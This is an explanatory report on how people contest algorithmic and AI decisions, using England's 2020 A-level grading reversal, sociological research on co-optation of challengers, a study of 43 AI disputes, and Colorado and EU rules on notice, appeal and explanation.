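# Designing Channels for Contesting AI Decisions That Cannot Be Quietly Co-opted

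## What an AI decision is and how people contest one

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place at university, and some of those decisions are wrong. Contestability is the practical ability of the people affected to challenge a decision and have it changed. The three main routes are an appeal against a single decision, an audit of the system behind it, and an objection from someone who works inside the organization. Any of these can exist formally but change nothing. This can happen through co-optation, in which an institution absorbs its challengers, or their demands, and so removes the threat they pose.

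### The A-level grades of August 2020

A levels are the exams that most 18-year-olds in England take to get into university. On March 18, 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled them because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades some other way.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. For every student in every subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought most likely and the student's place in a rank order. The teachers' grades were generous overall, and using them would have raised the share of top (A*) grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. So a statistical model predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject from the school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment, and the rank order determined who got which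 grade. In a made-up example, if the model predicted only two As for a class of twenty, the student in third place got a B, whatever grade the teacher had submitted. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because nothing could reliably predict results for such a small group.

Results came out on Thursday, August 13. According to Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020), 35.6% of grades were one grade below the one the teacher had submitted, 3.3% were two below and 0.2% were three below. Together, these made up 39.1% of grades, or about 280,000 of 718,000 entries.

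Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020) explained the official appeals process to students on the day of the results. Only the school could appeal, not the student. The school could argue that the exam board had used the wrong data or made a mistake in communicating the grade, or that the school's past results were a poor guide to that year's. Nobody could appeal against the teacher's grade or the rank order. Ofqual (2020) had explained in June that no one was better placed than the teachers to judge, and that moving one student up the ranking would move others down.

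Those are decent reasons for not reopening the teachers' decisions. But a student who got a B after their teacher had put down an A had no reason to dispute the teacher's grade. HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), which the higher-education think tank published three days before the results, argued that an appeal against an unfair grade would restore the teachers' judgment after an algorithm had overturned it. The rules left little room for such appeals. JCQ's *June 2020 appeals guidance* (2020), from the exam boards' joint body, records that the regulators had been directed to focus appeals on the accuracy and application of data.

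The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) found that there had been little human checking of individual results across the UK before release, because the appeal process "was expected to address any issues."

Most of the dates in this account come from the testimony of Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, in the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Scotland had already abandoned its own model after an outcry. Williamson responded by promising, in the Department for Education's *Triple lock for students ahead of A level and GCSE results*, that students could keep the calculated grade, appeal for the result of a valid mock exam, or sit a real exam in the autumn. On Friday, August 14, students protested outside Downing Street (Tidman, *A-level results*, 2020). The same day, lawyers for 18-year-old Curtis Parfitt-Ford wrote to Ofqual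 claiming that the grading was unlawful (Leigh Day, *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading*, 2020). On Saturday there was a second protest, and at about three in the afternoon Ofqual published its rules for mock-exam appeals. Williamson telephoned that evening to object that they were not government policy. Ofqual's board met at about ten, and Ofqual took the rules down the same night. On Sunday evening Ofqual decided to give up the model. On Monday, August 17, Taylor announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) that every student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

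The protests alone don't explain the reversal. The crowds were not huge, and *Hundreds of A-level students protest over results downgrades* (Jersey Evening Post, 2020) put one of them at around 300. The other three UK nations had reversed first, and there was also the threat of a court case. Taylor told MPs that the mock-exam route would have given 85% or 90% of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, and left a small number without them while university places filled up. Taylor was defending Ofqual, and this account shifts a fair amount of the blame to the minister. Williamson's explanation, in BBC News' *A-levels and GCSEs*, was that there were more inconsistencies "than can be resolved through an appeals process." In none of these accounts did an appeal under the official rules contribute to the reversal.

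The students had leverage, meaning the ability to make ignoring their challenge damaging for the institution. Hundreds of thousands of people got their results on the same morning. Each could ask the school for the teacher's grade and compare the two, and each had a university deadline, so delay would visibly harm them. Kolkman (2020), in *F\*\*k the algorithm?*, argued that a "critical audience" of this kind is a better check on a bad algorithm than efforts to make algorithms explainable. That may be true, but such audiences are rare. Loan applicants, for example, are rejected one at a time and don't know who else was rejected, so they have no group to join.

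Leverage also doesn't separate wrong decisions from defensible ones. The "whichever is higher" rule reversed bad and defensible downgrades alike, and left universities to find the places. A working appeal system could have told the two kinds of downgrade apart, though we can't know whether the original one would have. Schools Week's *Exam appeals soared in 2020 following process change* (2020) reported that schools challenged 3,610 A-level grades that summer and got 1,420 changed, but those figures date from after the withdrawal, when the main grievance had already gone.

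### What counts as an AI decision

In this report, an AI decision is any decision about a person in which the output of an algorithm, machine learning or AI system determines or influences the outcome. This includes decisions based on Ofqual's model, although it used ordinary statistics and some readers will object that it was not AI. The distinction matters little to the person affected. The Office for Statistics Regulation noted that people use "algorithm," "machine learning" and "AI" interchangeably, often for the same process, and applied its findings to all of them.

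AI decisions vary in how much people are involved. In some, the system produces a number and a letter goes out based on which side of a threshold the number falls. In others, an official reads a recommendation, thinks about it and signs. Between these are cases where officials sign nearly everything, so the decisions are effectively automated. In Ofqual's system, teachers ranked their students at the start, but hardly anyone was involved at the end.

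Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, take a yes-or-no decision apart. The decision maker cares about some fact it can't observe, $y$, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan. It holds a record of the applicant's features, $\tilde{x}$, which may contain errors. A model $\hat{p}$ turns the record into an estimated probability, and a threshold $\tau$ turns the probability into a decision:

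$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A lending decision is "epistemically" incorrect if the outcome changes because the record is false or because the model's output is not warranted by a true record. It is "normatively" incorrect if the record and the model are both sound but the applicant is an exception, someone with a poor-looking file who would have repaid. The decision is then wrong about whether the applicant would repay, which is what the lender set out to track. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside the further complaint that the rule itself is unjust.

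That last complaint was the main one in 2020. Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. Under a rule with a threshold of, say, 50%, all of them get an A. But in a normal exam year about 200 would get a B on the day, and Ofqual had instructions to keep results in line with normal years. So its system in effect picked the 200, using statistics and the teachers' rankings. Correcting the data may not help a student among those 200, because it may contain no error. The students were angry about the rule, but the official grounds of appeal dealt mainly with $\tilde{x}$.

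Nearly every dispute of this kind involves four parties. The developer builds the system, the deployer uses it to make or support decisions, the affected person lives with the result, and a regulator is supposed to oversee the others. In England in 2020, the exam boards were the deployers, but Ofqual was both developer and regulator. Taylor said Ofqual was building a national system with the boards and the education department, rather than regulating the boards' independent awarding of grades.

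### Appeals, audits and dissent

| Channel | What goes in | Who judges | What can come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | One decision, with grounds for thinking it wrong | A reviewer at the deployer, or an outside body such as a tribunal | The decision stands, or the reviewer reverses it |
| Audit | A system or organization, its records, and a standard | Someone other than the people who run it | Findings, and sometimes an order to fix what they describe |
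| Dissent channel | An insider's objection to, or report of, the organization's conduct | Managers, a board, or an outside authority | An inquiry, a change of course, or no action |

The differences in the last column matter most. Even a successful appeal normally fixes one case and leaves the rule in place for everyone else. An audit can address the rule itself, but often comes late and without the power to change it. The Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the grading models was something like an audit, because it assessed them against the principles of the office's own code of practice. It was published the following year, and the reviewers said at the outset that they would not judge whether any of the regulators had performed well or badly. Ofqual's advice to ministers was a little like dissent, though it came from one public body to another. Ofqual advised holding socially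 distanced exams and later warned that mock-exam appeals were extremely risky, but ministers heard the advice and acted against it both times.

Seeking recourse can look like contesting a decision, but the two are different. Freiesleben and colleagues explain that a person seeking recourse accepts that the decision was right and asks what to change, for instance which debts to pay off before applying again. A person contesting the decision says that it was wrong when it was made. An institution that offers only recourse does not concede that its decision was wrong. The autumn exams of 2020 were close to recourse, because students unhappy with a grade could earn another. Taylor later admitted that for many students the option was effectively gone, because universities could not hold their places.

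The second is consultation, where an institution asks for views, usually before it decides. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, look at consultations run by AI companies, such as Anthropic's exercise in which 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for its Claude models. They worry that the company chooses the questions and the participants, and keeps the right to decide which recommendations are feasible. Even an honest consultation can ask people to agree to a principle before anyone knows whom it will harm. Taylor's *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* reports that 89% of respondents had agreed with the aims of the standardization approach, but nobody yet knew whose grades it would lower, and their approval counted for very little by the middle of August.

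### Three questions for any channel

A widely used definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliamentary committee, an auditor or an appeals panel. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

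Any of these parts can be missing while the rest look healthy, so it makes sense to check each one separately. *Can the channel obtain the facts?* An explanation is of little use if the forum can't test it. *Can it rule against the institution?* A panel that may correct typing errors but not the rule can't do so on anything that matters. *Does the institution face consequences for ignoring it?* This question goes slightly further than Bovens, whose consequences attach to the conduct under judgment, because it also covers what happens when the institution hears the judgment and carries on.

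The Education Committee did badly on the first question. Its chair, Robert Halfon, recalled that on July 7 it had called on Ofqual to publish the model immediately so that the public could examine it, but Ofqual did not publish the details until results day. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the regulators held back partly because timescales were short and they did not want to make students anxious. The official appeals failed mostly on the second question, since a school could win an appeal over bad data but not on the ground that the formula had treated a student unfairly. The crowd in Westminster had no power to rule on anything and knew little about the model, but it passed on the third, which was enough on that occasion.

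Cohen and Suzor start from democratic theory and arrive at conditions that fit these questions fairly well: independent information, separation of powers, and the ability to organize. People without money or office usually gain leverage by organizing.

More powerful AI makes decisions harder to contest for two reasons. First, a flawed model makes the same mistake everywhere it is used, whereas a harsh teacher misgrades only a class, and appeals correct the model's mistake one person at a time, only for those who appeal. Second, the developer holds evidence that people need to contest the model's decisions. Cohen and Suzor describe a small group of private companies competing to build the most capable general-purpose models. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) points out that these companies write the rules and guardrails that shape what people can do with AI far downstream. It also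 distinguishes two sources of opacity, which are that the models are hard for anyone to understand and that the companies keep the data and internals secret. A bank that rents such a model may be willing to hear an appeal but unable to say why the model scored an applicant as it did. The developer has the training data and internal test results, which an outside auditor can see only if someone grants access or the law compels it. The people who can already see them are mostly the developer's own staff.

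## How institutions absorb challenges without yielding

Ofqual gave way four days after the results came out. Few institutions face such a sudden challenge, and one with more time can absorb its critics or their ideas and then carry on much as before. Since the 1940s, sociologists have studied how this happens, mostly in public agencies, unions, courts and the coffee trade.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

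Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in one of the poorest parts of the United States. The region already had powerful people in it, and the new federal agency's leaders promised to work through local institutions, which they called the grass-roots approach. The sociologist Philip Selznick argued in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) that this approach also helped the agency survive. He defined co-optation as absorbing new elements into an organization's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence.

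Selznick described two kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, the agency shares responsibility for power but keeps the power itself. The TVA worked with local farmers' associations whose members helped run its programs and appeared to have a say in them, but the agency still made the important decisions. In informal co-optation, the agency shares actual power, usually without announcing it. The TVA handed much of its farm program to the valley's agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers. These partners also gained the support of the TVA's farm staff against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. The valley's Black colleges had almost no part in the program.

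So co-optation can also change the institution, if the people it absorbs are powerful enough. The Farm Bureau had allies in Congress and could have done the TVA serious damage. Tenant farmers couldn't, and those who got anything mostly got a seat at a meeting. The same difference in power is likely to matter with AI systems. A deployer that invites rejected applicants onto an advisory panel may concede very little to them, while its largest customer can get a rule changed with a phone call.

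The pattern Selznick found in one agency has some statistical support. O'Toole and Meier (2004), in *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, analyzed five years of performance data from 500 organizations and concluded that individual partners in a public agency's network can bias its actions toward its more advantaged clients. That fits what happened in Tennessee, although performance data can't show whether an agency took on a partner to head off a threat.

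### What happens to the challengers

In *Political Parties* (1911), Robert Michels studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because their belief in democracy should have made them the last organizations to fall under the control of a few leaders. He thought they had done so anyway, for ordinary reasons. A mass party needs full-time staff, who become hard to replace because they learn skills the members lack and control the party's newspapers and money. Their income and standing depend on the party, so they have a reason to avoid anything that might get it banned or bankrupted. Keeping the organization going gradually becomes the goal, even if nobody is bribed.

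Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made a related argument in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), about four American movements: the unemployed and the industrial workers of the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s. They argued that poor people get concessions mainly through disruption, such as striking or crowding into a relief office until someone pays. Organizers tend to use such moments to sign up members and build a permanent organization. Officials often encourage them, because an organization with a chairman is easier to deal with than a crowd. The organizers then spend their time on meetings and fundraising, and the disruption dies down, leaving the organization with access to officials but very little leverage over them.

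The welfare rights movement is their clearest example for anyone designing an appeals process. Local groups won members by helping them claim special grants for things like furniture and winter clothing, which welfare offices could award case by case. Some states responded by replacing the special grants with flat payments. The groups there could no longer win grants for people, which removed much of the reason to join. Officials could defend the change because flat payments were also simpler to administer and arguably fairer.

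It's easy to find examples like these and conclude that co-optation is what usually happens. William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) is a useful check, because Gamson drew a sample of 53 American groups that had challenged some authority between 1800 and 1945 and coded what became of each. Gamson asked whether the group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative, and whether the people it spoke for gained the new advantages it sought. The answers give four outcomes, shown here with rough shares of the 53 groups:

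| | New advantages | Few or no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response: a little under two in five | Co-optation: about one in ten |
| Not accepted | Preemption: about one in ten | Collapse: a little over two in five |

Co-optation in this narrow sense, meaning acceptance without gains, was the rarest outcome, and far more groups simply lost. In a case of preemption, an institution might quietly fix its model while dismissing the people who complained. The fix helps those the model affected, but the complainants will have no more standing the next time something goes wrong.

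Gamson also disagreed with Piven and Cloward about the value of organization. In his sample, groups with a bureaucratic, centralized structure did better than the others. Jack Goldstone reanalyzed Gamson's data in *The Weakness of Organization* (1980) and concluded that organization made little difference, and that groups tended to succeed during national crises whatever their structure. A sample of fifty-three groups spread over a century and a half can't really settle this. But Gamson did find that groups willing to be disruptive were more successful than well-behaved ones, as Piven and Cloward would have expected.

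### Taking over the words and the standards

An institution can also leave its challengers alone and adopt their ideas. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) traces how this happened to community mediation in the United States. The movement began in the late 1970s, when activists set up neighborhood programs in which volunteers helped people resolve their own disputes. The activists thought the courts were slow, expensive and unresponsive, and wanted social justice and local control over how conflicts were handled. Over the next 25 years, the programs became steadily more entangled with the courts they were meant to replace.

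Coy and Hedeen divide co-optation into four stages, each with several steps. First, the movement and the courts begin to deal with each other. The courts then adopt the movement's language and techniques. Next, they absorb its people and programs, whose goals shift toward what the courts need. Finally, regulation makes the new arrangement permanent, and the activists have to decide how to respond.

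Both sides welcomed the early referrals because judges had too many cases and mediators had too few. But a program that gets most of its cases and money from a court has good reason to adopt the court's priority, which is often clearing cases. New York began funding its mediation centers in 1981 through a program that the court system ran. Many courts also started ordering people into mediation, although part of its original appeal was that it was voluntary. People who reached a mediator this way might get a good settlement, but they had probably never heard that mediation was supposed to give neighborhoods power over their own disputes.

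Coy and Hedeen built their model from this one movement and suggest only that other scholars may find it useful "in whole or in part." They also write about degrees of co-optation, which seems right. A sensible activist could have agreed to most of these steps, and some programs kept more independence than others.

In fair trade coffee, the written standard changed. Small importers and charities started buying coffee from farmers' cooperatives at a guaranteed minimum price, and later created a label to identify it for shoppers. To sell much more, they needed big companies. Starbucks began selling some fair trade coffee in 2000, under pressure from activists, and Nestlé put the label on one of its British products in 2005. Daniel Jaffee, in *Weak Coffee* (2012), argues that when a movement's main tool is certification, companies co-opt it mostly by getting the standards weakened. A company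 could buy a small share of its coffee on fair trade terms and still appear to support fair trade as a whole. The certifiers earned fees on the coffee that carried their label, so they had trouble refusing the largest buyers. In 2011 the main American certifier left the international fair trade system and opened its coffee label to plantations, which the movement had excluded to protect small farmers.

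People in the movement disagreed about whether this was a betrayal. Plantation workers are poor too, and larger sales meant that more farmers got the minimum price. But shoppers could not tell from the packet that the standard had changed. The same could happen with a certificate showing that an AI system has passed an audit.

### Procedures that count as compliance

An institution can neutralize a challenge without anyone trying to. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because the people around them expect a proper organization to have them. These structures may be useless for the daily work or even get in its way. An organization can then decouple the two, keeping the structure for outsiders to see while the work goes on separately. It avoids close inspection, and everyone assumes in good faith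 that everyone else is doing their job.

A lender might set up an AI appeals office for this reason and staff it with people who care about applicants, but never connect it to the team that maintains the model. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) describes a version that is harder to notice, in which an organization faithfully follows its own policy but the policy does little for the goal behind it. The appeals office might answer every letter within ten days, as promised, and pass any inspection that only checks whether the lender kept its promises, without changing how many people the model wrongly rejects.

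Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying what happens when the law starts to trust such structures. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and employment lawyers filled the gap, partly with internal grievance procedures. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) found that these professions were recommending the procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts had given that view much support. The courts later accepted it, and in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in two harassment cases that an employer could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment by supervisors, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. The defense doesn't apply if the harassment ended in a dismissal,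 demotion or similar action.

Edelman called the general process legal endogeneity. Employers invent a way to comply, it spreads until it looks like normal good practice, and judges then use it to decide what the law requires, so the regulated organizations in effect help write the rule. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues looked for this in federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They distinguished judges who merely mentioned a structure such as a grievance procedure, judges who treated it as relevant, and judges who deferred to it, taking its existence as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period, and it was more likely when the person suing had little power. Similarly, manufacturers ran the arbitration procedure for disputes over defective cars, and lawmakers then built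 it into "lemon laws."

Courts can reasonably give employers credit for a good complaint procedure, because they want employers to prevent harassment and fix problems quickly, and an employer that gets no credit has less reason to build one. The problem is giving the same credit for a bad procedure, which takes some effort to tell from a good one because it may still help people. For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed staff who handled complaints inside companies and found that these staff tended to treat discrimination complaints as personality clashes or poor management. An employee might be glad to be transferred away from a hostile boss, but there would be no record of a discrimination complaint for the employer or for the next employee with the same boss.

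An AI law that requires deployers to offer an appeal could easily have the same result. If judges or regulators treat the existence of an appeals process as proof that the decisions are fair, a weak process is worse for the affected person than none, because the deployer can cite it in court.

### Telling co-optation from compromise

Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in *Social Movement Organizations* (1966) that Michels had described one path among several. Some organizations grow more radical with age, some split, and some stay much as they were. Which path an organization takes depends partly on whether members joined for pay and status or for the cause, and on whether a rival group is ready to take them if the leaders become too moderate. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied a well-known exception to Michels, the American printers' union, where two permanent parties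 regularly replaced each other in office. Printers were well paid and respected, so a union leader who lost an election could return to the trade without losing much, and had less reason to cling to office.

Institutions may also have reasons not to co-opt. Holdo and Bengtsson point out in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* that challengers who work with an institution and get nothing new for it stop looking credible and independent, and so become politically irrelevant. This suits an institution that wants them to go away, but one that wants to look legitimate may need critics whom the public believes, and praise from a co-opted critic does little to convince anyone. Holdo (2019), in *Cooptation and non-cooptation*, treats both as strategies that elites can choose in response to protest. Institutions probably have little incentive to leave critics independent when hardly anyone is paying attention,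 as is normal for an AI appeals process.

A movement that goes quiet has not necessarily been defeated. *Four Stages of Social Movements* (Christiansen, 2024) lists success and going mainstream among the causes of decline, along with co-optation and repression. Institutionalization, the change from outside pressure to a recognized routine, can help a movement keep what it has won. The A-level students had enormous leverage for about four days, but once they had their grades, they had no reason to come back for the next group of students. Unlike a crowd outside Downing Street, a permanent right to appeal works in a quiet year and for a person no one else has heard of. A challenger who turns down every formal procedure for fear of co-optation will leave such people without a way to appeal.

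A co-opted movement can look like one that made an honest deal, because both usually got less than they asked for and both stopped protesting. The difference is in what each side gave up. In an honest compromise, the institution gives up something it wanted to keep, and the challengers drop part of their demand but can start protesting again if the deal goes wrong. In co-optation, the institution gives up little of substance, and the challengers lose their ability to start again.

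Suppose a tenants' group asks a screening company to stop counting eviction records more than two years old. The company offers a five-year limit, publishes the rule, and lets the group test whether it complies. That is a compromise, even if the group should have held out for three years. Now suppose the company keeps using all the old records but offers the group's leaders paid seats on an advisory council, under a confidentiality agreement. The leaders then have an income to lose and can't tell other tenants what they have learned. They may sincerely believe they are changing the company from within.

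It helps if challengers write down their demands before talks begin, because people's memories of what they wanted tend to change. It also helps to review the concession a year or two later, when it has started to cost money and press coverage has ended. Some cases will still be unclear. The mock-exam appeals of 2020 were a large concession, since Taylor expected them to satisfy most students. But they would also have taken most students out of the protest and left the rest to continue alone, whether or not anyone intended this.

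### Forty-three contests over AI

Most of this research is about movements and institutions from before machine learning. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on AI in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "protest," "lawsuit" and "petition," which gave 296 results. They added press reports and cases from two earlier studies of AI harms and of decisions to discontinue algorithmic systems. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept those in which identifiable people made concrete demands of an identifiable institution, and stopped adding cases when further ones taught them nothing new. That left 43 cases, including the one about A-level grades.

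One researcher coded all the cases and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled these after finding more. The coding sorts the institutions' responses into six types. Most cases involve more than one. The counts below come from adding up the codes in the study's table of cases:

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
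| Justify the algorithm | 20 | Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the A-level grading system "robust" and "dependable" |
| Avoid scrutiny | 16 | Non-disclosure agreements kept elected officials in a Missouri town from telling residents about a planned data center |
| Deny responsibility | 15 | Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, said that it made no hiring decisions |
| Deny or downplay the harm | 15 | Cruise, a robotaxi company, at first left out of its account to regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
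| Restrict who can challenge, or where | 9 | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it because it was based in New York |
| Concede a little, or delay | 6 | Amazon appealed a French fine over its monitoring of workers and continued the monitoring in the meantime |

Several of these arguments failed, including Workday's and Clearview's, which courts rejected. But the challengers had to spend time and money defeating them, and Pi and colleagues note that this burden is heaviest for people who have little of either. The Workday case was still unresolved at the time of the study.

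The study sorts outcomes into four levels. At the individual level, someone gets money or has a benefit restored. At the system level, the institution repairs or abandons the system. At the structural level, a law, a policy or the way an institution works changes, as when Germany's constitutional court struck down the legal basis for a police data-analysis system in the state of Hesse. The fourth level covers minimal or unresolved outcomes. A contest can produce results at several levels, in no fixed order. For example, the chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats before any of the lawsuits over harm to teenagers had been resolved.

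In the table of cases, institutions abandoned a system in 16 of 43 contests, but individuals got compensation or restitution in only seven. The abandonments are weak evidence that institutions will often give up a bad system, because of how the cases were selected. Some came from research on systems that institutions had discontinued, which would push the share of abandonments up. The rest had to attract a lawsuit, a regulator or a journalist to be included. Pi and colleagues say their cases lean toward high-profile disputes and do not claim that the 43 are a representative sample.

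The bias is a particular problem for studying co-optation. When an institution absorbs a complaint skillfully, the person who complained stops complaining, and there is no story to report. The "concede or delay" response is the closest to co-optation and the least common in the table, probably in part because the successful examples never became public. The coding may also miss some cases. The study's text describes Arkansas officials making exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting wider changes to a home-care algorithm, but the table doesn't record this as a concession.

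The cases can show how disputes develop. Pi and colleagues identify five things that affected the results: how clearly people could trace the harm to someone, whether the challengers formed a visible coalition, whether the institution had a cheap alternative, whether anyone could enforce a ruling, and how the challengers framed the problem. They argue that strength in one can't make up for the lack of another, so a large coalition doesn't help much if no court has jurisdiction. That's plausible, though a few dozen hand-picked cases can only suggest it.

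In 2018, for example, Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze military drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Employees later protested without success against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing deal with the Israeli government. The Nimbus contract doesn't allow Google to withdraw its services. Whether or not anyone wrote that term with the Maven protests in mind, Google had given up the ability to meet its employees' demand before they made it.

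Enforcement mattered most after challengers had won. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview, which largely avoided paying by arguing that it had no presence in Europe. By 2026, Idaho had still not fully carried out a 2017 settlement over its disability-benefits formula. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to treat enforcing a ruling as a separate stage of the fight, and to expect it to need as much pressure as winning the ruling did.

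### Where a channel can fail

Taken together, the older studies and the AI cases suggest where to look when a channel exists but nothing seems to change:

1. People can't get a case in. They may not know that a system judged them, or the permitted grounds may leave out the thing that went wrong.
2. The reviewer can't see the evidence, because the deployer or its supplier calls it a trade secret.
3. The reviewer owes their job, or their next case, to the institution under review.
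4. The institution fixes the one case and leaves the rule alone. The person who was most determined to fight now has no reason to.
5. The institution chooses its own auditor, or a standard gets weaker while the certificate stays the same.
6. Insiders raise an objection and managers treat it as a personal grievance, or find out who they are and punish them.
7. The channel wins a ruling, attention moves on, and nobody checks whether the institution obeyed.
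8. The people who run the channel come to depend on its survival, and avoid the cases that might put it at risk.

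## Getting a case heard: notice, reasons and evidence

Most people who could contest a decision never file anything. Suppose a company in Denver uses software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, and an applicant near the bottom gets a rejection email. To appeal, the applicant has to learn that software ranked them, find out why it ranked them low, get evidence that the ranking was wrong, and file while the job is still open. People drop out at every step, and a company that dislikes appeals can make each step harder without rejecting an appeal.

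### Learning that a system was involved

A new Colorado law covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record and summary, shows that the governor signed the law on May 14, 2026, and that its main duties begin on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the start.

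The employer must give clear notice before it uses the software. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a prominent posting or link near the point of contact is enough. The Denver applicant may well have scrolled past that link on the careers page, because few people think about how a company will judge them until it has rejected them.

Within 30 days of the rejection, the employer must send a more useful notice that describes in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask for the personal data behind the decision, correct factual mistakes, and request that a person reconsider. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as introduced, also allowed the applicant to ask for the system's name, version number and developer.

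These rights have large gaps. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026) points out that the right to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can correct a wrong employment date, but if the date is right and the score is wrong, they can only ask for human review. The employer must provide that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." The Colorado Senate's May 6 version of the bill, which the House amended further, let a deployer withhold trade secrets if it told the person it was doing so. That version also exempted many insurers and health-care organizations that follow other rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 they must normally give a violator 60 days to fix the problem first. An applicant whose employer ignores a request for review can complain but can't sue under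 this law.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The decision must seriously affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation separately lets people contest certain fully automated decisions.

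It is unclear whether Article 86's right to an explanation already applies. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published a regulation amending it, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) records. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment postpones the first three sections of Chapter III to December 2, 2027, for the listed high-risk uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system and the deployer's duty to tell people when it uses one on them. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant may therefore have a right to an explanation of a system that the employer doesn't have to disclose. The employer can also argue that no system legally counts as high-risk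 yet, and a court may have to settle the question.

### Why an explanation may not help

If the applicant does get an explanation, it is often a counterfactual one, which describes a change to the record that would have changed the result, such as "one more internship would have got you an interview." These explanations are easy to produce and understand, and they help with recourse, since the applicant learns what to do before applying again. Two papers from 2026 reach fairly pessimistic conclusions about whether they help someone who thinks the decision was wrong.

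Freiesleben and colleagues explain the problem with a rule that most people would accept: applicants with nearly identical records should get the same decision. Suppose the explanation shows a rejected applicant that the software would have accepted someone almost exactly like them. If the rule holds here, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it may be the acceptance, in which case the software should have rejected both.

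They call such a decision "somewhere contestable." As before, $\tilde{x}$ is the applicant's record and $\hat{d}$ the model's decision, while $d$ is the decision that the true probabilities would support. The explanation then establishes only that some record $x$ close to the applicant's gets the wrong answer:

$$\exists\, x:\quad \lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert<\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{d}(x)\neq d(x)$$

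Nearly every model makes mistakes like this near nearly everyone, so it's a weak reason to reverse one particular decision.

Two other popular methods have the same problem. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behavior around the applicant's record, and might reveal that longer experience counted against them. Such an odd result shows only that the model's estimates are off for some similar records, and the errors may be too small to change anyone's result. Anchors finds a few facts that are almost enough to determine the decision by themselves. If those facts seem like bad reasons, the model is again probably wrong somewhere among similar records. These conclusions also depend on the applicant's intuition being right. For example, a lender's model that marks down a very high income may look broken, but some people with very high incomes are self-employed and have irregular earnings.

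Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, see a counterfactual as powerful in one case, when it shows that the applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same. The applicant then has good grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. But that counterfactual is hard to get, because many are true at once and the employer picks which one to send. An explanation meant for recourse will leave out race and age anyway, because the applicant can't change them. So a company could send a helpful letter about internships and, perhaps without meaning to, omit the one comparison that would have supported a complaint.

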